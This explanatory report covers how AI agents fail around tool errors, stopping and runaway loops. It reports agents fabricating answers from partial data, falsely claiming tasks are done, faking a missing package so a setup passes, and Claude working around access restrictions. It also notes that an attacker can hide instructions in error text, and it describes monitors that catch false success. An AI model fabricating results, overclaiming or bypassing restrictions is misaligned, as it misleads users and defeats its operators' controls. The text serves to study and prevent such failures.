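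The same software made no measurable difference on 24 longer tasks that Kraishan (2026) assembled for *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*. The score depends on each task's final state, so one better decision may not change it. The software also gives no advice on ambiguous errors, and it classed one of the three explicit errors in those tasks as ambiguous. It recognized errors poorly on ToolMaze too, attaching the right advice to only 30 percent of them. A program given the type of every error scored 17 to 19 points higher, even though it put its advice in the tool's result, the less effective place.

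In a small test of the note, a coding agent had to fetch data from a service that refused access because a token was missing. With the note, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without it, the agent wrote a file of results in 5 of 12 runs, although it had received no data to compute them from.

Using these notes with every tool would be risky. Advice to retry could cause a refund to be paid twice. An attacker could also hide instructions in an error, because the note copies the error text into a user message, and models tend to treat user messages as more authoritative than a tool's output.

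### Loud and quiet faults

All of these remedies work only for loud faults, which produce an error message. A quiet fault returns a well-formed result that is wrong or incomplete. If `list_charges` returned only the first of the customer's two charges, the refund agent would have no reason to retry and would probably tell her that the shop had charged her once.

Kraishan compared loud and quiet faults in 1,920 trials. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3, each in an ordinary version and a reasoning version, which writes out long working before it replies. Each faulty trial contained one fault. The loud faults were a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed argument. The quiet fault was a changed result, such as a number off by 20 to 60 percent or an item missing from a list. Another language model read what the agent wrote next and judged whether the agent had treated the result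 as a problem.

| Result of the tool call | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| Explicit error | 91.3% |
| Plausible but wrong value | 58.8% |
| Correct value | 26.8% |

The results for the three loud faults were within a point of one another, although the faults call for different responses. This suggests the models were reacting to the presence of an error message. Some of the 58.8 percent in the middle row may be false alarms that happened to coincide with a real fault, since the last row shows that agents also raised a problem with more than a quarter of correct results. Kraishan tried asking the agent to check every result on only one pair of models, and it made no difference.

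The reasoning models detected fewer faults than their non-reasoning counterparts, by 9.3 points on average (16.6 for Qwen3, 6.2 for Claude and 4.0 for DeepSeek). The reasoning models were also 10.4 points more likely to change their next action after a fault, but they recovered no more often. Three pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule. The detection measure may also be unfair to reasoning models, because it counts only what the agent wrote in its reply and would miss a fault that a model detected in its reasoning but didn't mention.

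After a fault, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12.5 to 22.2 percent of trials, depending on the fault. They usually changed the arguments between calls. Agents repeated exactly the same call three times in fewer than 2 percent of trials, so a harness that checks only for identical calls would miss most of the repetition.

Kraishan also measured recovery, by comparing the final state of each faulty trial with that of a fault-free run by the same model. Two fault-free runs matched only 63.3 percent of the time. A missing tool clearly did harm, lowering the match rate to 39.9 percent. Quiet faults barely changed the rate, at 60.4 percent, but the comparison misses cases where the agent only reads a wrong number and passes it on to the user, because the database is still correct.

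Quiet faults do much more damage when later steps depend on the wrong value. In *RITE*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) recorded runs of nine e-commerce workflows and stopped each recording at an important result. A model then took over from that point with the correct value, a plausible wrong value or an explicit error in its context. In one example of a plausible wrong value, a tool labels a viewer of local football videos as interested in "blockchain" because one video mentioned digital fan tokens. Across ten recent models, the success rate with the wrong value was about half the rate with the correct one, and the wrong value did more harm than an explicit error.

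Every model started from the same history, so the researchers could see where recovery failed. Models often didn't recognize that the value might be wrong. Even when they did, they didn't always fetch the value again, and when they fetched the right value, they didn't always use it in the answer. Adding a checking step made models notice the problem and refetch the value more often, but improved their final success only slightly.

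### Answers built on partial data

When a tool fails and the agent can't recover, the best outcome is that it reports the failure honestly. The worst is that it fabricates, meaning it states as fact a specific answer that the tool results don't support. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) measured how often each happens. They gave four models 30 tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server, and made one tool fail in each of 2,100 runs.

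DeepSeek-V4 gave a correct answer in 67.6 percent of these runs and fabricated one in 5.5 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5 was nearly as accurate, at 62.9 percent, but fabricated in 19.0 percent. Llama-3.1-70B fabricated in 18.7 percent and Llama-3.1-8B in 25.9 percent. In the remaining runs, the agent said that it couldn't get the data or gave no answer. The type of fault had a still larger effect on fabrication than the choice of model. These are the results for six of the nine types, rounded to whole percentages:

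| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38 | 22 | 40 |
| Malformed output | 16 | 28 | 56 |
| Permission denied | 15 | 78 | 7 |
| Timeout | 15 | 25 | 60 |
| Login required | 13 | 53 | 33 |
| Database locked | 6 | 39 | 55 |

In one run with partial data, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up correctly and reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00", when the true figure was $48,750. Kaynar and colleagues count this as a fabrication because the agent stated a wrong value as fact. Many people would call it an honest mistake, so the 38 percent isn't a rate of outright invention, although both kinds of error mislead the user.

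A denial contains nothing that the model could mistake for data. To test whether this mattered, the researchers made the same call fail at the same point and changed only what it returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2 percent of runs when the call returned partial data, and in 16.0 percent when it returned a message that the data was unavailable. The difference was large for DeepSeek-V4 (25 percent against 0) and small for Llama-3.1-8B (37 percent against 33).

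On persistent faults, agents that retried the failing call three or more times fabricated answers in 7.0 percent of runs, compared with 20.7 percent for agents that retried at most once. This doesn't mean that retrying reduces fabrication. Only a call that visibly fails counts as retried, so runs with partial data, which produce the most fabrications, mostly fall into the group with few retries. When access was denied, agents fabricated in 11 to 15 percent of runs however often they retried. The agents that retried three or more times also got the right answer less often, in 10.9 percent of runs compared with 45.1 percent, because they had usually met a fault that no retry could fix.

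The more likely explanation is that agents accept partial data as soon as they see it. In 91 percent of runs with partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the faulty call at most once. The other 55 runs are too few to tell whether repeating the call more than once would have helped.

Written reasoning seemed to reduce fabrication. When Kaynar and colleagues had the same models act without writing out their thoughts first, fabrication rose from 17.3 to 25.6 percent, while the share of correct answers didn't change. This seems to conflict with Kraishan's finding that reasoning models notice fewer faults, but Kraishan compared separately trained models rather than the same models with and without written reasoning.

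An instruction never to make up values lowered the fabrication rate to 13.7 percent overall. The rate fell from 15 to 6 percent after a denied permission but stayed about the same with partial data, at 40 percent compared with 38. A model that mistakes half a table for the whole table has no sign that the instruction applies.

Neither the four models nor Kraishan's six were among the strongest of late 2026. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that quiet faults remain a problem for newer models, but don't include a fabrication rate for those models.

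### When the agent can get around a denial

Agents rarely recovered from a denied permission, partly because the test stopped them from changing a file's permissions. When the researchers lifted that restriction, DeepSeek-V4's rate of correct answers on this fault rose from 9.7 to 81.9 percent, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from 0 to 4.2 percent.

This counts as a success in a test where nobody minds the agent opening the file, but on a real system somebody may have locked the file on purpose. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several cases in which Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping, for example to reach data that required a token or a fee. The company found little real-world harm but cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed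 Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

The error message alone often doesn't show whether a barrier is accidental or deliberate. If an agent must not bypass a restriction, the harness should block the calls that would bypass it.

### Checking answers against tool results

Many fabrications leave evidence that ordinary code can find, because the tool results are in the context and most of them are structured data. Kaynar and colleagues used this in a monitor that examines an agent's answer before the user sees it:

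1. Code extracts the main values in the answer and looks for them in the tool results. If none of them appears there, it objects.
2. If the answer contains no value to check, code asks the agent to restate its result.
3. If the answer is a sum, average or count, code recomputes it from the rows the agent retrieved and objects if the two differ. This happens before any objection under the first check, so that a correct total doesn't look like an invention.
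4. A second language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, checks whether the answer addresses the question that the user asked.

If there is an objection, the answer goes back to the agent, which may revise it once. Sonnet also monitors the run after an error and can suggest a different approach, such as giving up on a call that will never succeed.

| Final answers, in percent | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
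|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 45.6 | 17.3 | 37.1 |
| Code checks only | 54.7 | 13.4 | 31.9 |
| Code checks and the check by Sonnet | 56.3 | 10.8 | 33.0 |

The code checks provided most of the gain in correct answers and more than half of the drop in fabrications. An earlier version of the monitor only asked a language model whether each answer was fabricated. Of its 118 objections, 46 were to wrong answers and 39 to correct ones, so it was not much better than guessing. The final version lowers the share of correct answers for some models. With the full monitor, Claude Haiku 4.5's share fell by 5.7 points, although it fabricated 6.9 points less often.

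The monitor was weakest against partial data, where it reduced fabrication only from 38.3 to 32.1 percent. With the code checks alone, fabrication was 40.7 percent, no better than without a monitor. The checks miss the incomplete data because recomputing the $32,000 total from the rows the agent received gives $32,000 again. Sonnet couldn't help much in these runs because it starts monitoring only after an error, and it never intervened in 224 of 324 runs.

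Catching such an answer requires information that the faulty result doesn't contain. Kraishan recommends validating tool results as they enter the context, before the model uses them. For the sales table, code could query the database for the table's row count and compare it with the number of rows the tool returned.

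## Stopping before the task is done

The agent that added up half a sales table also stopped too soon. Its reply contained no tool call, so the harness ended the run and passed on the wrong total. Engineers use "termination" to mean the model signaling that it has finished, the task actually being complete, or the harness ending the run. Any of these can happen without the others. The refund job, for example, is complete once the customer has both her $49 and her email, even if the model hasn't signaled that it has finished.

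| Model signals it has finished | Task complete | Harness ends the run | Refund case |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | The refund and email have gone out, and the model tells the customer so. |
| yes | no | yes | The model tells the customer that her refund is on its way, but never requested it. |
| no | yes | yes | After the email, the model keeps looking up charges until it hits the step limit. |
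| no | no | yes | The run hits the step limit after the refund but before the email. |
| yes | yes | no | The model writes "All done", but the harness accepts only a call to `final_answer`. |
| yes | no | no | Code finds no refund in the record and sends the model back to work. |
| no | yes | no | After the email, the model looks up the charges once more. |
| no | no | no | The model has found the two charges and requests the refund. |

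A premature stop occurs when a run ends as complete although the task isn't, as when the model promises a customer a refund but never requests it. A run cut off by the step limit is also unfinished, but its trace shows that a limit ended it, so the shop's staff can pick up the case.

A test that records only whether a model achieved the goal misses whether it also reported the result correctly. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models household tasks in a simulator, such as turning on a lamp, and required a final report on the result. Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B each achieved the goal in about 40 percent of runs. Doubao both achieved the goal and reported it correctly in 37.1 percent of runs, but InternVL did so in only 17.4 percent, because it often ran out of steps without reporting anything.

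### A reply without a tool call

Ending the run on any reply without a tool call, as line 5 of the loop does, usually works, because an agent that has finished has an answer to give and nothing left to call. But three other kinds of reply also contain no call:

- An empty reply, which the harness returns as the answer.
- A truncated reply, in which the model hits its token limit while explaining its plan, before it has written the call.
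- A chatty reply, such as "I'll refund the second charge now", which announces a call without making it.

A harness can easily detect an empty reply. It can usually detect a truncated one too, because most model services return a code that shows why each reply ended. Some harnesses use that code badly. According to documentation quoted in Wang and colleagues' survey of frameworks, Vercel's AI SDK ends the loop on any code other than the one for tool calls, so a truncated reply would end the run.

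Conversational replies are harder to catch because their format is valid. In one example from *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), Qwen3.7-max was supposed to carry out a research project, but after four turns and about 65 seconds it wrote up a hypothesis and ended with "Ready for your next instruction." It had run no experiments and scored zero.

Wang and colleagues measured the effect with eight models on two-step jobs, such as moving a meeting and then notifying the participants. When a reply without a tool call returned control to the user, 53.8 percent of runs completed the job, and 45.5 percent stalled because the model wrote text instead of acting and the simulated user had nothing to add. When code checked the state of the job and told the model to continue, 81.1 percent of runs completed the job. That version also changed how the harness addressed the model, so the stopping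 rule may not account for the whole gain.

The trace can also hide the problem. The same researchers found that the coding agent OpenHands marks a run as "finished" whenever a reply has text but no tool call. OpenHands has a separate status for stuck runs, but it doesn't apply that status to a run that stops calling tools halfway through its task.

### How often coding agents stop early

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files with command-line programs that developers use. They counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. In 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread, although all the files would have fitted in its context window.

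Of these incomplete reviews, 52.8 percent contained a false claim of completeness, 27.5 percent didn't mention the gap and 19.6 percent disclosed it. Runs with a false claim missed 58.2 percent of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4 percent for runs that opened every file. The researchers made the file sets demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behavior, so the rates for everyday work may well be lower.

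Agents also stop after checking too little. DeployBench asks agents to set up the software for published experiments. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) notes that 102 of 181 failures on this benchmark came from stopping too early. The agents had run some checks, but these didn't cover the whole task.

Sometimes an agent does the work but fails to deliver it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done". It had uploaded the result to the wrong copy of the project, so the changes never reached the request that the user wanted updated. In that study, 69.3 percent of the unfaithful claims overstated how far the work had succeeded.

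### Why "done" is weak evidence

A model writes its report from its context without checking the state of the task. If the context contains an error, as in the 49-cent refund, even an honest report can be false.

"Done" is also useful evidence only if it appears much more often after successes than after failures. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' closing messages with the final state of the database in 9,876 simulated customer-service runs. In the airline and retail tests, 22 percent of runs failed, and the agent claimed success in nearly half of those failures. Even if every successful run had ended with such a claim, about 12 percent of the runs claiming success would have been failures, compared with 22 percent of all runs.

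In the telecom test, only 3 percent of failures ended with a false claim of success. This may be because the simulated customer could check the result, but one such test isn't enough to establish the cause.

Training may also encourage false reports. If the people or programs grading a model see only its final message, a confident claim of success can earn more reward than an honest account of partial work. Smyth and colleagues consider this a plausible explanation for their results but didn't test it. They note that OpenAI attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts.

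A model's report of completion can change even when the state of the task doesn't. In another experiment by Wang and colleagues, nine models had finished one step of a two-step task. When the researchers removed the tool for the second step and said another system would handle it, false reports of completion rose from 6.2 to 64.4 percent. Some models may have taken "completed" to mean that they had nothing left to do.

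A model's claim that it is done is better treated as a request to stop than as proof of success, but an admission of failure deserves more trust. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents built other agents, nine final reports were unsupported, and all nine claimed completion. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure.

Newer models can also fail to report that a task is complete. GPT-6 Astra correctly identified the stage of the task in all 726 of its mid-task reports on telecom jobs, so it never claimed completion early. But once a job was complete, only 48.1 percent of its reports identified it as complete.

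### Can a second model check?

Advani tested whether another model could catch a false claim of success by reading the run. He tried five models as judges, with several prompts, and none had an AUROC above 0.65, even when given the full task specification. AUROC here is the chance that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The judges tended to treat confident closing language as a sign of success.

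A simple classifier trained on word patterns scored about 0.83 on new tasks. When it flagged the most suspicious 10 percent of runs, it caught 72 percent of the false successes, compared with 13 percent for the best judge. But half of its flags were false alarms, and it did much worse when moved between the airline and retail tests.

The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so stronger judges may do better. A judge that could query the shop's database would also have evidence that a transcript may lack.

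### Making the agent show its evidence

In *When May an Agent Stop?*, Liu (2026) proposes a stricter rule called evidence-carrying termination. The agent can end a run as complete only if code can trace every required part of the answer back to the tool results.

The method uses three records. Before the run, a trusted person or program writes a contract that lists the required parts of the answer and what counts as evidence for each. During the run, code keeps a ledger with a receipt for every tool call. When the agent tries to stop, it submits a certificate. For each claim, the certificate gives a value, the receipts that support it and the calculation that produces the value from those receipts.

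Liu tested the method on questions about data, but a claim in the refund job might look like this:

```
{"slot": "refunded_cents", "value": 4900,
 "evidence": ["r2"], "transform": "identity"}
```

Suppose the contract requires the amount refunded, supported by one receipt for this customer's order. The check then runs as follows:

1. The certificate includes digests, which are short fingerprints of the task description and the ledger. Code compares them with the originals, and they match.
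2. The certificate fills the required slot, `refunded_cents`, and adds no forbidden ones.
3. Receipt `r2` exists and shows that the call to `refund_charge` succeeded.
4. There is exactly one receipt, and it concerns the right customer and order.
5. The contract permits the transform "identity", which copies a value unchanged.
6. Code copies the amount from `r2`, gets 4900 and finds that it equals the claim.

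The run can now end. If the model had never requested the refund, it would have no receipt to cite, and an invented receipt would fail at step 3. If the payment system had refunded 49 cents, the claim of 4900 would fail at step 6. After any failure, the run continues, and the harness has a code identifying the reason.

### What the test found

In August 2026 Liu compared this check with three alternatives. The first, a critic from an existing agent program, approved many answers by simple rules. The second was that program's controller, which adds a recovery attempt to the critic. The third was a language model that read the full trace and judged whether the agent could stop.

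The agent attempted each task from two starting points, one where it had all the evidence it needed and one where some was missing but it could still get it. The main results cover 22 tasks, with three attempts from each starting point.

| Stopping check | Premature stops, of 66 incomplete starts | Wrongly continued, of 66 complete starts | Supported completions, of 132 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing critic | 47 | 0 | 84 |
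| Controller | 40 | 0 | 92 |
| Critic with the full trace | 18 | 21 | 64 |
| Evidence-carrying termination | 0 | 0 | 97 |

Reading the full trace made the critic more cautious about stopping, but it also kept the agent working in 21 runs that could have ended. The certificate check never stopped the agent too early or kept it working unnecessarily. Judging by the totals, though, only 31 of its 66 incomplete starts led to a supported answer within the limit of four decisions and three extra tool calls, compared with 26 for the controller.

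On average, the check used 0.9 more decisions, 4,653 more tokens and 2.3 more seconds per run than the controller, and cost about a quarter of a cent more. That seems worth paying to avoid falsely promising a refund.

However, the tasks favored the method because they were all synthetic, with exact answers that code could recompute. In an earlier test on fixed snapshots of runs, the check approved none of 288 faulty cases, while the full-trace critic, running on the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, approved 56. But Liu had designed those faults around the rules the check enforces.

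Even a valid certificate shows only that the record supports the answer, not that the requirements are complete or that the record is true. If the payment system refunds 49 cents and the model reports 49 cents, the claim passes every step, because this contract doesn't require the refund to match the duplicate charge. The contract doesn't mention the email either, so the run could end without one. And if the receipt records a refund that never reached the customer, the check will still accept the claim.

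### Stopping when the task is impossible

An agent is meant to continue after a failed check, but sometimes nothing it can do will complete the task. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) made tasks impossible by removing a required tool, such as the one for payments. They told nine models to judge whether each task was feasible before starting. GPT-5.5 wrongly went ahead on 23.5 percent of the impossible tasks and Qwen3.5-9B on 73.9 percent. In the payment example, stopping early cut the cost of the run by more than 90 percent.

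An agent that recognizes an obstacle doesn't always stop and report it correctly. In *Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026), an agent running on GPT-5.5 worked on 64 blocked tasks, such as recovering eleven records when only five had ever existed. It identified the obstacle in 84.4 percent of the tasks, but stopped and correctly reported it in only 40.6 percent.

The researchers then had software search for changes to the harness that would raise the rate of correct stops. Rewarding only correct stops raised it from 45.3 to 93.8 percent on the tasks used for the search. But on new tasks in a retail test, the same approach left correct stops at 25 percent and cut success on feasible tasks from 59.4 to 28.1 percent. A harness chosen for both correct stops and success on feasible tasks kept that success rate at 59.4 percent. Tests of honest stopping therefore need to include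 feasible tasks too, or an agent can score well by giving up.

A clear way to report failure also helps. Matter asked agents to set up software that depended on a package they couldn't obtain. The model in SetupX, an agent built for such work, faked the package in all 16 runs when the prompt had no rule against it, and in 15 of 24 runs when the prompt had one. SetupX uses other models to verify the setup, but it recorded most of the setups with a faked package as successes.

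In a simpler agent that Matter built, a direct rule and a clear way to stop and report the problem together prevented faking in all 16 runs. The existing agents also needed a dedicated tool call for reporting the problem. One of them, Repo2Run, improved only after Matter also replaced the agent's prompt with one that emphasized passing tests less.

The robot-control benchmark *CodeActionBench* (2026) provides such an exit. Its agents call `done` when they have finished or can't continue, and use a separate argument to report whether they succeeded. In the refund job, the agent could use a similar call to end the run and pass the customer to the shop's staff without claiming that she had been refunded.

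## Failing to stop

An agent can also make the opposite mistake and keep working when the run should have ended. This happens in four ways, each with its own remedy:

- A loop has no bound, meaning that no code limits its steps, time, tokens or cost. It runs until the model happens to stop or somebody kills the program.
- A loop makes no progress. The refund agent keeps looking up a charge that doesn't exist.
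- Work continues after completion. The customer has her $49 and her email, but the agent rewords the email and sends it again.
- Delegation keeps starting new agents. The refund agent hands its task to a second agent, which hands part of it to a third, and so on.

A limit on the whole run will eventually end it in all four cases, but the agent can waste a lot of money or send a lot of emails before then.

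### Why the model's own exit is not a bound

Suppose a programmer removes the step limit from the ten-line loop. Now only a reply without a tool call can end the run. If q_r is again the probability that the model stops at step r, the probability that a run passes n steps is

P(N > n) = (1 − q_1)(1 − q_2) … (1 − q_n)

If the probability of stopping, q, is 0.2 at every step, the average run lasts five steps. But about 1 run in 87 goes past 20 steps, because 0.8^20 is 0.0115. A shop that handled a thousand requests a day would have 11 or 12 of these runs.

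Even so, only about 1 in 5 billion runs would pass 100 steps if q stayed at 0.2. But each step adds to the context, and a context full of repeated attempts may make another attempt more likely. Some of the ReAct runs got stuck like this.

If q fell to 0.02 after the tenth step, about 1 run in 11 would pass 20 steps and 1 in 57 would pass 100. If q started at 0.2 and halved at every step, about 65 percent of runs would never end. These values of q are illustrative, but a programmer can't rule them out by reading the code. A limit of 20 steps makes P(N > 20) zero whatever the model writes.

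### Searching code for endless loops

Many programmers leave out such a limit or put it in the wrong place. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched 6,549 public Python projects for loops that could keep calling a model or a tool without one. Their program, IAL-Scan, analyzes the code without running it:

1. It converts each project into a common list of loops, model calls, tool calls, additions to the context, limits and exits. This includes loops that agent frameworks hide. In LangGraph, for example, a programmer can declare that the tool stage leads back to the model stage without writing a loop.
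2. It connects the items in a graph, where an arrow from one item to another means that the first can lead to the second.
3. It finds the groups of items in which every item can lead back to itself. These are the feedback paths.
4. It discards paths that the agent can't reach, and paths that neither do anything costly nor add to the stored history.
5. For each remaining path, it works out what decides whether the path repeats, and looks for a limit that covers it. An exit that depends on the model's reply doesn't count as a limit.

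This left 340 candidates in 264 projects. GPT-5.5 filtered out those that looked harmless, and the researchers read the code behind the remaining 74. They confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects. The other six candidates had a limit that the program did not detect, such as a default of three iterations.

| What repeats without an effective limit | Failures | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retries after an error or a rejected output | 17 | 10 |
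| Tool calls | 16 | 11 |
| Conversation between several agents | 14 | 13 |
| A cycle of stages in a workflow | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that start the agent again | 7 | 2 |
| Agent runs, delegation or evaluation | 5 | 4 |

Retries are the most common cause, so endless loops often come from code that programmers write to recover from errors. Of the 68 failures, 65 could run up charges for model calls and 19 could fill the context window.

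One of the failures is in NVIDIA's `ai-virtual-assistant` project. Simplified, the code does this:

```
1   while True:
2       reply = model(messages)
3       if reply has no tool calls and no text:
4           messages.append("Respond with a real output.")
5       else:
6           return reply
```

In the ten-line loop, an empty reply ends the run too early. This code asks again instead, and usually the next reply has some text, which line 6 returns. But if the model keeps sending empty replies, lines 2 to 4 repeat forever, and the history grows with each pass. A step limit on the surrounding agent wouldn't help if it counted this whole loop as one step. Allowing three attempts and then returning an error would fix the problem.

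### What the search missed

To look for failures that IAL-Scan had missed, Hou and colleagues ran two other detectors on the 264 projects with candidates. The coding agent Codex found 50 of the 68 failures, although it hit a time limit or an error in 75 projects. GPT-5.5, reading one file at a time, found 23. Together they flagged 239 places that IAL-Scan had not reported, seven of which were real failures.

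Nobody checked the other 6,285 projects in the same way, so the total number of misses is unknown. The filtering by GPT-5.5 also varied between runs. Two repeats of the whole analysis kept 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed failures.

The researchers found code that could loop without an effective limit in 47 projects, or 0.7 percent of those they searched. The share of runs that fail to stop could be higher or lower. Some of these loops may have ended normally every time anyone ran them. The study also leaves out agents that repeat useless work until they reach a limit, because their code looks sound, and it covers only Python and eight frameworks.

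### An accounting agent's $50,000 hour

In one case from Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Google Cloud's security business, a runaway AI agent ran up a $50,000 cloud bill. Churchill (2026) retells the case in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, and Pogorelec (2026) also reported the cost in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*.

A financial company had an agent that reconciled anomalies in its accounts, with permission to read and change the billing databases. The agent came across a corrupted value, and the formatting tool it called to fix the record failed. It then tried one correction after another, making more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour. The calls cost about $50,000, and the agent also disrupted live transactions. No attacker was involved. (Outsiders can cause similar costs on purpose by sending an agent a request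 or document that keeps it repeating paid calls.)

That is more than four calls a second, at an average of about $3.30 each. A model that made one call per reply and waited for each result would rarely work that fast, so the agent may have made many calls in parallel. At the average price, a limit of 100 calls would have kept the bill to around $330. That limit might not have protected the transactions, since a few wrong changes to a live database can disrupt them.

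### Limits on steps, time, tokens, money and retries

No single limit covers every kind of runaway.

| Limit on | Stops | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | A run that keeps asking the model for another reply | One reply that contains hundreds of tool calls |
| Time | A run that is slow or stuck | A run that does its damage quickly, like the accounting agent's |
| Tokens | Long contexts and long replies | Expensive tools that use few tokens |
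| Money | Any spending that code can price in advance | Harm that costs almost nothing, such as duplicate emails |
| Retries | Repeats of a failed call | Calls that the model changes slightly each time |

Hou and colleagues list the step limits in LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's kit, but note that developers can omit them or choose values too high to be useful. Since a step can contain many tool calls, a harness should limit calls as well as steps.

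A time limit works only if something can interrupt the run. Code that checks the clock between steps will wait forever for a tool call that never returns, so each call also needs its own timeout.

A spending limit can't rely on the cloud provider's bill. InfoQ (2026) reported that Amazon's cloud logs a model call within minutes, but its cost appears in the billing data a day later. The accounting agent would have finished long before then. Churchill recommends checking the budget before every paid action.

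To keep a run within a spending limit, the harness adds the highest possible price of the next call to what the run has already spent, and refuses the call if the total exceeds the limit. Suppose the limit is $2.00 and the run has spent $1.90. The harness would refuse a call that could cost 15 cents but allow one that could cost 8 cents. If the model requests ten 8-cent calls in parallel, each would pass the check on its own, but together they could take the total to $2.70, so the harness has to reserve 8 cents for each call before it checks the next.

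Retry limits can multiply. If the network software tries each request three times, the harness tries each tool call three times, and the model issues the call three times, one failing action produces 27 requests, even though each part stays within its own limit of three. A single counter shared by all three parts would keep the total at three.

### Covering the whole feedback path

A limit works only if it applies to everything that can repeat. Suppose the shop adds a second model to judge the refund agent's email, and runs the agent again whenever the judge rejects it:

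```
1   approved = False
2   while not approved:
3       email = run_agent(task, max_steps=10)
4       approved = judge(email)
```

Each run of the agent stops after ten steps, but nothing limits how many times the judge's feedback can start another run. If the judge requires an apology in the email and the agent's instructions forbid one, the program never ends. A programmer who found the step limit in the code might wrongly conclude that the program was safe.

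With delegation, the number of agents can grow exponentially. Suppose that each agent may take ten steps and starts three others. The first agent starts 3, those start 9, and those start 27. By the fifth round of delegation there are

1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364

agents, which can take 3,640 steps between them. All of them obey the ten-step limit. A limit on depth would stop the growth, but even five levels allow 364 agents.

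If each new agent gets a fresh copy of the original step limit, the total number of steps allowed grows with the number of agents. A shared budget avoids this. The harness gives the first agent's run 50 steps, say, and every agent that descends from it draws on the same 50. Alternatively, an agent can divide its remaining steps among the agents it starts. Both designs keep the total limit at 50 however many agents there are.

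The same budget should cover the judge, the retries and any model-written summaries of the history. When the budget runs out, the harness also has to stop background agents and commands, because they may keep running after the main loop ends.

### Detecting a run that makes no progress

A run can waste its whole budget on useless steps, so it helps to notice early when nothing is changing. The simplest detector checks for the same call several times in a row, but it can miss loops because agents often vary the arguments, as they did in Kraishan's trials.

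A better detector looks at whether a step produced anything new:

```
1   seen = {}; idle = 0
2   after each step:
3       if now < wait_until: continue
4       new = False
5       for call, result in step:
6           if result is an error or empty:
7               mark = (call.name, kind_of_error(result))
8           else:
9               mark = (call.name, call.arguments, clean(result))
10          if mark not in seen: add mark to seen; new = True
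11      if new: idle = 0
12      else:   idle = idle + 1
13      if idle == 3: report "no progress"
```

Line 7 ignores the arguments of a failed call, so four failures of the same kind look alike even if the model changed the charge ID each time. Line 9 keeps the arguments of a successful call, because refunding four different charges is progress. The function `clean` removes details such as timestamps, which would otherwise make every result look new. Line 3 pauses the detector while the harness has a record of an earlier request that is pending.

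The table applies this detector to five invented sequences, alongside a simpler one that objects to four identical calls in a row.

| Calls and results | Right decision | Identical-call check | Detector above |
|---|---|---|---|
| `list_charges` four times, with the same list each time | Stop | Stops | Stops |
| `refund_charge` for four invented charge IDs, each "charge not found" | Stop | Continues | Stops |
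| `refund_charge` for four real duplicates, each "ok" | Continue | Continues | Continues |
| `list_charges` four times, a minute apart, while a refund is in a queue | Continue | Stops | Continues until the deadline |
| `send_email` with four wordings of one confirmation, each "sent" | Stop | Continues | Continues |

The first and fourth rows contain the same calls and results. A detector that uses only calls and results can't classify both correctly, so the harness also needs to track whether a refund is pending. When a refund times out, the harness can set `wait_until` to ten minutes later. It should do this only once for each refund, or an agent that kept retrying could extend the deadline forever.

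The harness could also provide a tool that checks the list every minute and returns only when the refund appears or the deadline passes. This would replace up to ten model replies with one.

In the last row, the task is already complete, but every email is different, so the detector counts each one as progress. Code can catch this by checking the shop's records for the refund and the confirmation email, and ending the run once both exist. This check is useful even with a strong model such as GPT-6 Astra, which often failed to recognize completed telecom jobs.

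The detector would also miss an agent that reads one irrelevant web page after another, because each page is new. Only a limit will stop that run unless there is a way to check whether the pages are relevant.

A check that flags a run when recent calls have returned nothing new can raise false alarms. An agent looking for a file may reasonably try several empty folders before it finds the right one. The harness could therefore respond to the first alarm by telling the model that its recent calls have returned nothing new, and end the run only if the next few steps are no better.

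### The cost of cutting runs off

Strict limits also end runs that would have succeeded or have already succeeded. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues studied this in *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), using Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of timed tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. When an agent runs out of time, the benchmark still tests the files and programs it left behind, and this work passed in 11.8 percent of the timeouts that were graded.

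Roughly one in nine of the agents that timed out had completed the task but hadn't ended the run. They may have been checking their work, or they may have failed to recognize that the task was complete. A harness that recorded every timeout as a failure would have misclassified these runs.

Timeouts also accounted for more than half of the failed attempts. The share varied by harness, from 18 percent with Google's Gemini CLI to 68 percent with Anthropic's Claude Code. The researchers gave some of these agents up to 32 times the original time limit to see how many had just needed more time.

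At the normal time limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with OpenAI's Codex harness than with Terminus-2, the benchmark's own harness. The longer time limit closed most of that gap, and it cut the gap for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini from 30 points to 5. Much of the difference between the harnesses was therefore in speed.

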